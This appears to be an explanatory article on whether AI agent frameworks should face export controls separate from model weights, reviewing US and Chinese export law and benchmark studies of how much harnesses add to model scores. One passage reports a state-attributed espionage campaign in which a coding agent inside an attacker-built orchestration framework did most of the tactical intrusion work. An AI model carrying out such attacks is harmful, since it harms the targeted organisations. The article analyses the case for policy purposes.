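# Whether AI agent frameworks should be export-controlled separately from model weights

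## What an agent framework is and what controlling it would mean

An AI agent framework is the software around an AI model that lets it carry out a task, where the model alone could only produce text. The framework runs the model in a loop, connects it to tools such as a command line or a web browser, keeps a record of the work and sometimes divides that work among several agents. Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before transferring certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments already apply them to advanced chips and have begun to apply them to AI models. A newer question is whether governments should also list agent frameworks as a strategic technology, separate from the models inside them.

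Two decisions in 2026 made this a practical question. In June the US Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In October China proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. The list includes agents as well as models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

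### Model, weights and framework

A large language model takes in text and produces text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

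Everything in an agent other than the model is more or less ordinary software. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Engineers usually call the framework a "harness" or "scaffold". Some reserve "framework" for libraries such as LangChain, which developers use to build agents. The wider sense is the useful one for export control, because the question is what a foreign buyer gains from everything that is not the model.

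Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write the same split formally. An agent is a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H the framework, and the framework has six parts:

H = ⟨I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩

I_obs turns raw signals, such as terminal output or a screenshot, into input the model can use. C selects what goes into the prompt. L is the loop, I_act turns the model's output into real operations, S stores the state of the work, and V checks and constrains it. H doesn't include the weights, so a developer can change H without changing M. The resulting change in the agent's score is the framework effect.

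### One bug, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that lets customers with expired passwords log in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. The framework first assembles a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes, a message on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, a note of the current folder, and, last, the programmer's request.

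The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, which here would be to run a command that prints the file with the login code. The request is only structured text containing a tool's name and some arguments; the model cannot open the file itself. The framework reads that text, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

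Most of the work is repeating that step. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a plausible sequence for a request of this kind: the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a complaint from the linter (a program that looks for simple errors) and runs the tests once more. The result of a failed test is added to the prompt as text, and the model's next output responds to it, so a basic retry needs no special mechanism.

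An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and the prompt keeps growing as it does. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can handle in one call. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. Besides this simple form of memory, Codex has a more ambitious one, in which the agent keeps notes from one session to the next.

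The basic loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, whether or not the password bug is fixed. Some frameworks therefore add a verifier. Barbaste and colleagues found that in the open-source agent OpenHands, a language model can judge each finished run and send the agent back to work. OpenHands also checks for five kinds of stuck behaviour, such as repeating an action that keeps failing. The smallest system in their study only limits cost and the number of steps.

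The planner in Codex is a tool that the model calls to write and update a list of steps. The sandbox limits what commands can access on the machine, but in Codex it covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere need their own guardrails. Orchestration splits a task, assigns the pieces to one or more agents and combines the results. For example, one agent might trace the password fault while another writes a test for it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, agents can start further agents. Aider, an older open-source system, is designed to run a single agent.

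The amount of software all this takes varies widely. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton and Stanford, covers the essentials in roughly 100 lines of Python, with no orchestration. Codex had about 1.1 million lines of Rust in July 2026. Most of the code in the large products is for safety, user experience and extensibility, and the small system's reported test scores are in the same range as those of far larger ones, though with different models. A regulator would therefore learn very little about what an agent can do by counting lines of code.

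### Four meanings of "agent technology"

In a draft rule or headline, "agent technology" may mean published framework code, which anyone can download. Barbaste and colleagues report that ten of their eleven agents, including Codex, fit this description.

The term "agent framework" may also refer to a company's private framework. In May 2026, Google announced that it would replace Gemini CLI, which it had developed in the open, with Antigravity CLI, a compiled program without published source code. Users can run it but cannot readily study or alter it. Other private frameworks never leave their owners' servers.

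With a hosted agent service, the customer sends a task and gets back a result, while the model and most or all of the framework stay on the supplier's machines. Neither weights nor source code changes hands, so a government that wants to restrict the service has to regulate access to it, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June.

Developers increasingly train models to act as agents, building planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights themselves, a trend Guo and colleagues call internalisation. Export controls on weights would cover these abilities, but controls on frameworks alone would not.

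Separate controls would therefore matter most for private frameworks. Published code is already available abroad, the provider of a hosted product can keep its code in the country, and a trained model falls under whatever rules apply to weights.

### How export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that explains how to use them, lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

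In the United States, controlling agent frameworks separately would mean adding an entry for them to the Commerce Control List. The list describes each controlled item and gives the reasons for controlling it. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a chart of countries, and a mark in the cell means that the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security handles the application, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it. They have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

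End-use and end-user rules cover nearly all American products, including those without an entry on the control list. Under these rules, the government may refuse a licence if the buyer wants the item for a military purpose or takes part in weapons proliferation. A framework can therefore need a licence today, depending on who wants it and why. A list entry would add a licence requirement based on the framework's own characteristics.

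Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A release doesn't require a file transfer, because BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* includes spoken and written exchanges, as well as inspection that reveals the technology. An engineer who explained the design of a controlled framework to a foreign colleague in a California office might therefore need a licence for the conversation. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licences in 2019, about 44 per cent of them for Chinese nationals. A change of ownership is an export in itself only if the item is a spacecraft.

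Chinese law draws that line elsewhere. China's 2002 technology export regulations, which WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency, publishes in English, cover transfers abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Under that wording, a foreign purchase of a Chinese company can count as a technology export. This is relevant to Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus, which China ordered Meta to undo. China also keeps a catalogue of prohibited technology, which companies may not export, and restricted technology, which they need a licence to export. They may freely export technology outside the catalogue if they register the contract, as the commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*.

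American export controls exempt published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published if the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies this rule to open-source projects generally, and guidance from Global Affairs Canada contains a similar exemption for technology in the public domain. The American exemption doesn't cover some encryption software or files that a machine can use to make the frame of a gun. The government could add framework code to these exceptions, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

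### The argument in six premises, and its rivals

The argument for separate control starts from a gap. American controls on chips and weights assume that larger training runs are the main source of new capability, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out. If much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model, those controls leave that software unguarded, and a rival could join an imported framework to a model it already has. To get from this worry to a rule that lists frameworks, an advocate needs six premises:

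1. Frameworks add much capability to a given model.
2. The gain belongs to the framework, and it lasts as models improve.
3. That capability matters to security or national power.
4. A licence requirement could keep it from rivals.
5. A rule can define it without catching ordinary software.
6. No other instrument does the job better.

One espionage campaign supports some of these premises and counts against another. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it attributed to the Chinese state. The group's operators had built an orchestration framework around Anthropic's own coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski report an estimate that the system did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, against roughly thirty targets. This supports premise 3 fairly directly. It is weaker evidence for premise 1, because nobody ran the same campaign without the framework. It counts against premise 4,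 because the operators made the framework themselves from tooling that independent analysts found unsophisticated and largely open source.

Premise 4 also has a history in American law, where it is called foreign availability. Since 1969 Congress has directed the government to consider whether buyers can get a comparable item from another country in a quantity sufficient to make the control ineffective, which for a framework may be a single copy.

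The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had a probability of 0.8 and they were independent, the probability that all six are true would be 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The premises are not independent (a framework that took years to build might be both more valuable and harder to copy), so the figure only illustrates that six fairly likely premises can be unlikely to all be true.

People who reject the conclusion do so in two different ways. Some would license the whole agent as the foreign user receives it, including the model, the framework and the terms of access. Guo and colleagues provide the technical basis for this view, arguing that performance is a property of the model and framework together. A framework's score with one model may then say little about its score with another, and a list entry for the framework alone would be based on the wrong measurement. Supporters of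 this position can accept that frameworks matter a great deal and still dispute premise 2 or premise 6. Their position is hardest to defend when a framework is exported without a model to a buyer who already has open weights.

Others would leave frameworks uncontrolled and focus on controlling chips or weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that export controls work reasonably well on objects officials can trace and badly on code anyone can copy, as the United States learned when it tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. The paper makes this point about open weights, but it applies more strongly to published framework code, which is far smaller and needs no special hardware to store or read. It applies much less to a private framework that has never left its owner's servers. People can take this position without thinking frameworks are weak, if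 they reject premise 4 or doubt that any official could write the definition premise 5 requires.

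## How much a framework adds to a fixed model

Premise 1 is that frameworks add much capability to a given model. Researchers test this by running one model in several frameworks on the same tasks. The differences they find range from almost nothing to 48 percentage points, and much of that range comes from which frameworks they compare. Replacing a crude or poorly suited framework with a competent one can raise a score by tens of points, while switching between competent frameworks has often changed it by only a few.

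### Scores, effects and interactions

Let S(m, f) be the score of model m in framework f, which is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that the two complete together. The framework effect of replacing framework f₀ with f₁ is then:

S(m, f₁) − S(m, f₀)

The size of the framework effect depends on the baseline framework, f₀. A bare model would score close to zero on most agent tasks, so using it as the baseline would attribute almost the whole score to the framework. Researchers therefore use a working framework as the baseline, but a weak one makes the gain from every alternative look larger.

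The effect can also differ from one model to another. The interaction is the size of that difference:

[S(m₁, f₁) − S(m₁, f₀)] − [S(m₂, f₁) − S(m₂, f₀)]

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide real numbers for these formulas in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models in three frameworks on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real software problems from open-source projects. The minimal framework could not retry a failed tool call or shorten a long prompt. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the work after each step and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

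| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Effect, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | +13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | +8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | +8.5 |

The full framework added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for GPT-5.4, and this 4.5-point difference reversed their ranking. GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points in the minimal framework and trails by 2 in the full one. Kimi K2.6 made most of its gain at the first step, with retries and shorter prompts, and GLM-5.1 at the second. Some of these differences may be luck, since a single task in one of the two runs is worth half a point.

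If a framework added the same amount to every model, an official could write that it adds ten points, and this would be true for every buyer. When the gain varies widely between models, the official first has to ask which model the buyer will use, and the answer may be out of date as soon as the buyer switches models.

### How large the effect can be

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in each of three frameworks on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 ran to completion.

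The baseline was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In the second framework, planner-actor-rater, one model plays three roles: it proposes steps, carries them out with tools, and then accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, and a fresh prompt then carries the plan out. These are the results for the 86 harder questions, in per cent correct, with attempts that ended in a software error counted as wrong:

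| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 | 60 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 | 66 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 |

Starace's headline gap for Opus 4.7 is 28 points, but the table shows 14. The figures differ because a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service spoiled 314 attempts, all in the two planning frameworks. The table counts these attempts as wrong, while the headline figure leaves them out, which raises Opus 4.7 to 84 per cent in its best framework. Counting them as wrong understates how well the planning frameworks perform, because the fault had nothing to do with the quality of a plan. But the fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long conversation, so the lost attempts may well have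 been on the hardest questions, and leaving them out would then overstate performance. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

ReAct also had different tools, using a web browser where the planning frameworks used a search tool and a text editor. Because of this, the comparison can't show an engineer whether planning itself helps. The difference matters less for export control, since a buyer would receive the tools and the loop together. However, the search tool relied on the model provider's own search service where there was one, and exporting the code would not export that service.

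The two planning frameworks had identical tools, so differences in tools can't explain the gaps between their scores. Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points higher in planner-actor-rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the frameworks affect all five models equally (p < 0.0001). Neither framework is better for every model, so an official who ranked them using Haiku would get the order wrong for Gemini.

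The winning framework used fewer tool calls and output tokens than ReAct, which counters the common objection that the winner in such comparisons simply uses more. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt. Planner-actor-rater averaged 9 calls and 3,100 tokens, and planner-then-executor used even less.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public scoreboard run from Princeton. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe how they built it with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues take three figures from it: gaps of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for GPT-5, and of nearly 48 for o4-mini. All three match HAL's own results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which covers 50 tasks drawn from the larger set. The same page also has gaps that are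 much smaller:

| Model | Higher score (cost) | Lower score (cost) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 50 ($248) | 2 ($32) | 48 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54 ($259) | 6 ($87) | 48 |
| o3 | 46 ($483) | 0 ($586) | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 46 ($163) | 12 ($58) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 ($506) | 34 ($128) | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 ($1,331) | 34 ($382) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 54 ($1,600) | 46 ($400) | 8 |

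In the three cases that Zhang's team cites, SWE-Agent scored higher than HAL's generalist framework. SWE-Agent has a command interface designed for editing code, while the generalist framework uses the same general tools on every benchmark. Across HAL's tests on these tasks, SWE-Agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Nearly all of these scores come from a single run. With 50 tasks and one run each, chance could separate two equally good frameworks by almost 20 points. The gaps of 34 and 48 are well beyond that, but the gaps for the two Opus models are not. The better run also cost four times as much for Sonnet 4.5 and almost eight times as much for o4-mini at high reasoning. But spending can't explain every gap, because o3's run that scored zero cost more than its run that scored 46.

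The scores near zero are suspicious for another reason. When the same model fixes half the bugs in one framework and one in fifty in another, the low score probably comes from trouble with the format for tool calls or the procedure for submitting an answer, not from a lack of programming knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues warn that frameworks can fail silently and so make a model look weaker than it is. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which agents saved their changes to the project's history before submitting, so the grading software, which looks only at unsaved changes, received an empty file. Adding one check before submission raised the success rate by more than two per cent. These effects are real and can be very large, but a buyer who notices the fault can often fix it without importing anything.

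### Small effects between finished products

The differences between frameworks are smaller when researchers compare ones that people already use for daily work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks modelled on the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a valuation spreadsheet or a slide deck for a client. Bankers wrote a checklist for each task, usually with more than a hundred items, and an agent's score is the weighted share of items its files satisfy.

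The team ran two models in three open-source frameworks, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0 in OpenHands, 53.2 in OpenCode and 52.9 in Goose. GPT-5.2 scored 54.5, 56.1 and 56.7. Repeated runs of the same model and framework varied by up to 1.5 points, so even the 2.2-point gap for GPT-5.2 is only slightly larger than the noise. Running time varied much more. GPT-5.2 took 977 seconds per task in OpenCode and 1,771 in OpenHands, although it scored slightly higher in OpenCode.

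All three frameworks can run code, edit files and call outside data sources, and the test supplied the same data and office software to each. The models mostly lacked knowledge of banking. When Lau and colleagues added notes on banking conventions and formatting to the prompt, scores rose clearly. A company could build such notes into a private framework, which would then have a much larger effect on this kind of work. The valuable part would be a few pages of professional advice added to ordinary agent software.

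Newer coding results show a similarly modest difference. In Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 86.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with Anthropic's Claude Code and 83.4 per cent with OpenCode.

The evaluation organisation METR compared two of the best-known commercial frameworks with those it had written for testing. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not do measurably better in their own makers' products, Claude Code and Codex respectively, than in METR's default frameworks. One of those is a very simple ReAct loop, and the other, Triframe, consults an advisor agent before every action.

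Small gaps can also result from a test that has become too easy. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a top score of 97 per cent on that test by September 2026, when Vals AI had already stopped running it on new models. The top-scoring run used Mini-SWE-agent, the framework of roughly 100 lines. Another framework could add at most three points to that model's score. Whether harder tasks would reopen the gap depends on how frameworks and models develop together, which is the question behind premise 2.

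### The baseline decides much of the answer

The measured gain from a framework depends partly on the baseline framework it is compared with, as three groups' tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code show. METR found no gain. Zhang and colleagues cite a gain of 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, where the model scored 45.9 per cent in the test's standard framework and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. HAL's team found a gain that it called drastic. The tasks also differed, so the baselines can't fully explain the different results, but HAL's case shows that a respectable baseline can become outdated.

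CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research papers. HAL usually ran it with CORE-Agent, a specialist framework that had beaten the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that the HAL team published a score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, and within days the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent in a far better result from a framework built on Claude Code. The team spent three days checking the result and then declared the benchmark solved. Its results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, adds that some of the original grading had been wrong. The automatic score in Claude Code was 77.8 per cent, and correcting the grading by hand raised it to 95.5. The grading errors had therefore lowered the score by nearly 18 points, as much as many of the framework effects in this literature.

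The same change affected other models differently. Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9 per cent in the generalist framework and 44.4 in CORE-Agent, according to HAL's page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. HAL's page on *Claude Code* lists the model at 62.2, though perhaps with a different reasoning setting. The older Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code (42.2) than in CORE-Agent (51.1). The test has only 45 tasks, so that nine-point drop amounts to four tasks and could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that Opus 4.1 gained anything from Claude Code, which helped its successors a great deal.

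For export control, the right baseline is the framework the foreign buyer already has. If f_new is the imported framework and f_own the best one available to the buyer without a licence, the gain from the import is

S(m, f_new) − S(m, f_own)

where m is the buyer's own model. Most leading coding agents publish their source code, as Barbaste and colleagues found, so f_own is rarely a crude loop. It is more likely to be something like OpenCode or OpenHands. The comparisons between finished products are then the relevant ones, and they give premise 1 much less support than the 48-point gaps do.

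The best evidence against this reading comes from xAI. Zhang's team reports that xAI's Grok 4 model scored 58.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and between 72 and 75 per cent in xAI's own framework. A government might want to protect a gain of about 15 points over a capable open-source alternative. But a company has good reason to tune its framework to its own model and to a well-known test, and the comparison includes no other company's model. A buyer with a different model might gain less. Testing this would require running several models in both a private framework and the best free ones.

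### Does the model or the framework matter more?

Zhang's team argues for a stronger claim than premise 1: on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the framework often matters more than the model. The argument rests on dividing up the variance of the scores. Take every combination of model and framework in an experiment. The total variance is the sum of three parts:

Var(S) = variance between models + variance between frameworks + interaction

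The first part uses each model's average score across all frameworks, and the second uses each framework's average score across all models. Frameworks account for about 88 per cent of the variance in the nine scores in the first table, models for 3 per cent, and the interaction between the two for 9 per cent.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. The study used a testing system called Corral to vary model and framework independently across more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds. The team first used a separate set of questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each field. It then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from those estimates, the task, the framework and the amount of detail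 in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance and the framework for 1.5 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Zhang's team chose three models for their similar positions on a coding leaderboard and designed three frameworks to differ widely. Corral's models differed widely, from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, while its two frameworks differed only in how the model wrote down its actions. Corral also treats tools as part of the task environment and gives both frameworks the same ones. For export control, the relevant definition of a framework is wider and includes tools, so the 1.5 per cent figure leaves out the contribution of one of the framework's main parts.

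These shares of variance depend heavily on which models and frameworks were tested. Suppose the first table included a fourth, much weaker model that scored 20 in all three frameworks. The share of variance between models would rise from 3 to 95 per cent, and the share between frameworks would fall from 88 to about 3, even though the frameworks would help the original three models as much as before. A government deciding on a licence therefore needs to know how many points the framework would add for a particular buyer.

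In another experiment in the Corral study, the researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including the tool calls and their results. On tasks with a known procedure, such as building a machine-learning model to predict a material's properties, one or two correct steps were enough for agents to beat their usual score. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better frameworks alone won't fix weak reasoning. The study tested only three models, the newest from 2025, so it can't establish this for current systems, but it suggests that frameworks help most where the procedure is already known.

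### The same model, different problems

An average score can hide differences in which tasks two frameworks solve. The clearest example is now dated. Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source agents, all using the 2024 model GPT-4o, on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite.

The best framework solved 147 problems, or 49 per cent. Between them, the five frameworks solved 184, or 61 per cent, but every framework solved only 52 of these. The best framework missed 37 problems that the same model solved in another framework. The other four solved between 102 and 119 each, missing between 65 and 82 of the 184. The usual measure of the framework effect, the gap between the best and weakest frameworks, was 45 problems, or 15 percentage points.

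Hao's team overestimates how much human-designed frameworks leave unused when it judges this by the 37 missed problems, because models also succeed and fail by luck. If GPT-4o had a 30 per cent chance of solving a certain problem in every framework, it would solve the problem at least once in five attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, even though the frameworks made no difference. To separate luck from the framework, the team would have had to run one framework five times and count how many problems it solved at least once. Only the excess over that number would be due to the variety of frameworks. A user who wanted all 184 solutions would also need a way to tell which of five answers was right.

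The choice of agents raises a further doubt, because all five were top performers on this benchmark. Developers who compete on a benchmark tend to adjust their prompts and tools to it, and some of the resulting gain disappears on other work. Kapoor and colleagues found an extreme example in TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A framework distributed with the benchmark included some of the test's own examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and it discarded the results.

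### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a unit for comparing such improvements across different tasks. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If m(C) is a model trained with an amount of compute C, the gain from replacing f₀ with f₁ is the number k for which

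S(m(kC), f₀) = S(m(C), f₁)

They applied the idea to several kinds of improvement made after a model's initial training, including tool use, prompting methods and scaffolds. They estimated that most of these helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The estimates relied on published results, not new experiments.

The unit is attractive for export control because American policy already restricts computing power. A framework worth five times the training compute could, in principle, offset much of a chip shortage. But k depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points on some test. A framework effect of 5 points then has a k of about 3. On a test where ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same effect has a k of 10. The interaction also gives each model its own k, so a framework still has no single value. The unit can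 even mislead badly when the baseline is broken. Raising o4-mini's score from 2 to 50 per cent inside HAL's generalist framework might take an enormous increase in training, even though the model could already solve half the tasks.

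## Whether the gain lasts as models improve

Premise 2 is that the gain belongs to the framework and lasts as models improve. Control lists change slowly, while the leading companies release new models every few months. If a new model can do unaided what an older model needed last year's framework to do, requiring a licence for that framework protects very little. Most of the gain has disappeared on the best-known coding test, but frameworks still make a large difference on newer and harder tasks, and with small models.

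### The absorption argument

Developers now train models on agent tasks, in which the model calls tools, sees the results and earns a reward for finishing. Agents that plan, run the tests before submitting and try another approach after an error finish more tasks, so training strengthens these habits. Older frameworks had to enforce them in code, for example with a compulsory planning stage or a rule that sent the agent back to work when a test failed. Once a model does these things unprompted, that code adds little and can waste time and tokens. Guo and colleagues describe a further stage, in which developers use records of earlier runs to update the model and the framework together.

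A model can take over decisions from the framework in this way, but it still needs other software to open files, enforce permissions and start a second copy of the model. If this argument is right, planning, checking and error recovery will lose their value as framework features, while tools, storage and sandboxes, which any competent framework already has, will stay necessary.

To test the prediction, let g(m) be the framework effect for model m, measured from a baseline framework f₀. If absorption is happening, g(m) falls as m gets better. Arithmetic alone also pushes it down, since a model that scores 90 in the baseline framework can gain at most 10 points. One way to correct for this is to take the share of the baseline's failures that the better framework turns into successes:

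r(m) = g(m) / (100 − S(m, f₀))

If g falls while r holds steady, the test has become too easy. If both fall, the models probably need the framework less.

### Shrinking gaps on SWE-bench Verified

Guo's team collected public scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, range from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent across frameworks, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, range only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

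The fall from 20 points to about 4 is not decisive, because both ranges mix different models. In the first range, the score of 33.6 dates from June 2024, before Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, and the other five scores lie between 49.0 and 53.6. In the second, the score of 73.2 belongs to Opus 4 and the two higher scores to Opus 4.5. Opus 4 alone ranges from 67.6 to 73.2, and Opus 4.5 from 76.8 to 77.6.

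Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Beyond the Model* by testing the same frameworks across models. Their baseline is mini-SWE-agent, the minimal framework with one shell tool. The table gives each framework's gain over it in percentage points, with r in brackets.

| Framework | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +9.6 (20%) | +4.1 (12%) | – |
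| OpenHands | +13.6 (29%) | +5.5 (16%) | – |
| Shell and editing tools | +10.4 (22%) | +7.5 (21%) | +5.6 (17%) |

For SWE-agent and OpenHands, r fell by more than 40 per cent in one model generation, so the ceiling can't explain the whole decline. For the loop with shell and editing tools, r barely changed between the two Sonnet models. Absorption seems real on this test, but uneven.

Meanwhile the minimal framework kept rising with the models inside it. Mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.0 with Opus 4.7. The top score of 97 per cent that Vals AI recorded belongs to Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2) came close behind, also in mini-SWE-agent. Three companies' models were within a point of one another, in a framework so plain that SWE-bench's own leaderboard uses it to compare models on equal terms. (Its famous 100 lines are only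 the core. The programmer Simon Willison puts the package at about 9,000 lines in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.)

Private frameworks kept a small lead for a while. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5 in its own framework, about 4 points above the same model in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.7 then scored above 80.9 per cent in mini-SWE-agent. Anyone who had obtained Anthropic's framework to gain those 4 points could have gained as much by waiting for Opus 4.7.

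*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a similar change in a test of compliance with banking conduct rules, which compared five frameworks on 156 cases each. The choice of framework clearly affected DeepSeek V4 Flash (p = 0.003) but had no detectable effect on its successor, V4.1 Flash (p = 0.92). This is only weak evidence of a change, because the study's overall test for differences between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

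### Harder tasks reopen the gap

Hu's team also ran ten Chinese open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full product. On SWE-bench Pro, which also consists of repairs to existing software, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained only 0.6 points, scoring 34.3 in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent.

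ProgramBench gave the opposite result. In this test, an agent must write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the newest models did consistently better in OpenCode. Across all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1, 52.5 and 52.8. A third test, with varied tasks in unfamiliar code, also favoured the stronger models.

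The runs suggest why. When rebuilding the program jq, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent tried out the original 133 times, used up its effort on small details and passed 25 per cent of the tests. Hu's team then added several components, including helper agents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. With these additions, the agent tried out the original 43 times and passed 68 per cent of the tests. Helpers with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered scores. So did a component that shortened the agent's history, apparently because it removed details the agent needed later.

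*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested the same improved frameworks with models of different strength and also found that mid-strength models gained the most. Weak models often failed to load the framework's instructions, or loaded them and didn't follow them. Strong models had few failures left to fix. If this pattern is general, the largest gains will move to harder tasks as models improve, and each new framework gain will be temporary on the task where it was first measured.

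Starace's GAIA study tested the absorption argument directly, with a registered prediction that better models would gain less from the framework. Within Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easier questions when attempts spoiled by the software fault were left out. The largest gap between frameworks was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

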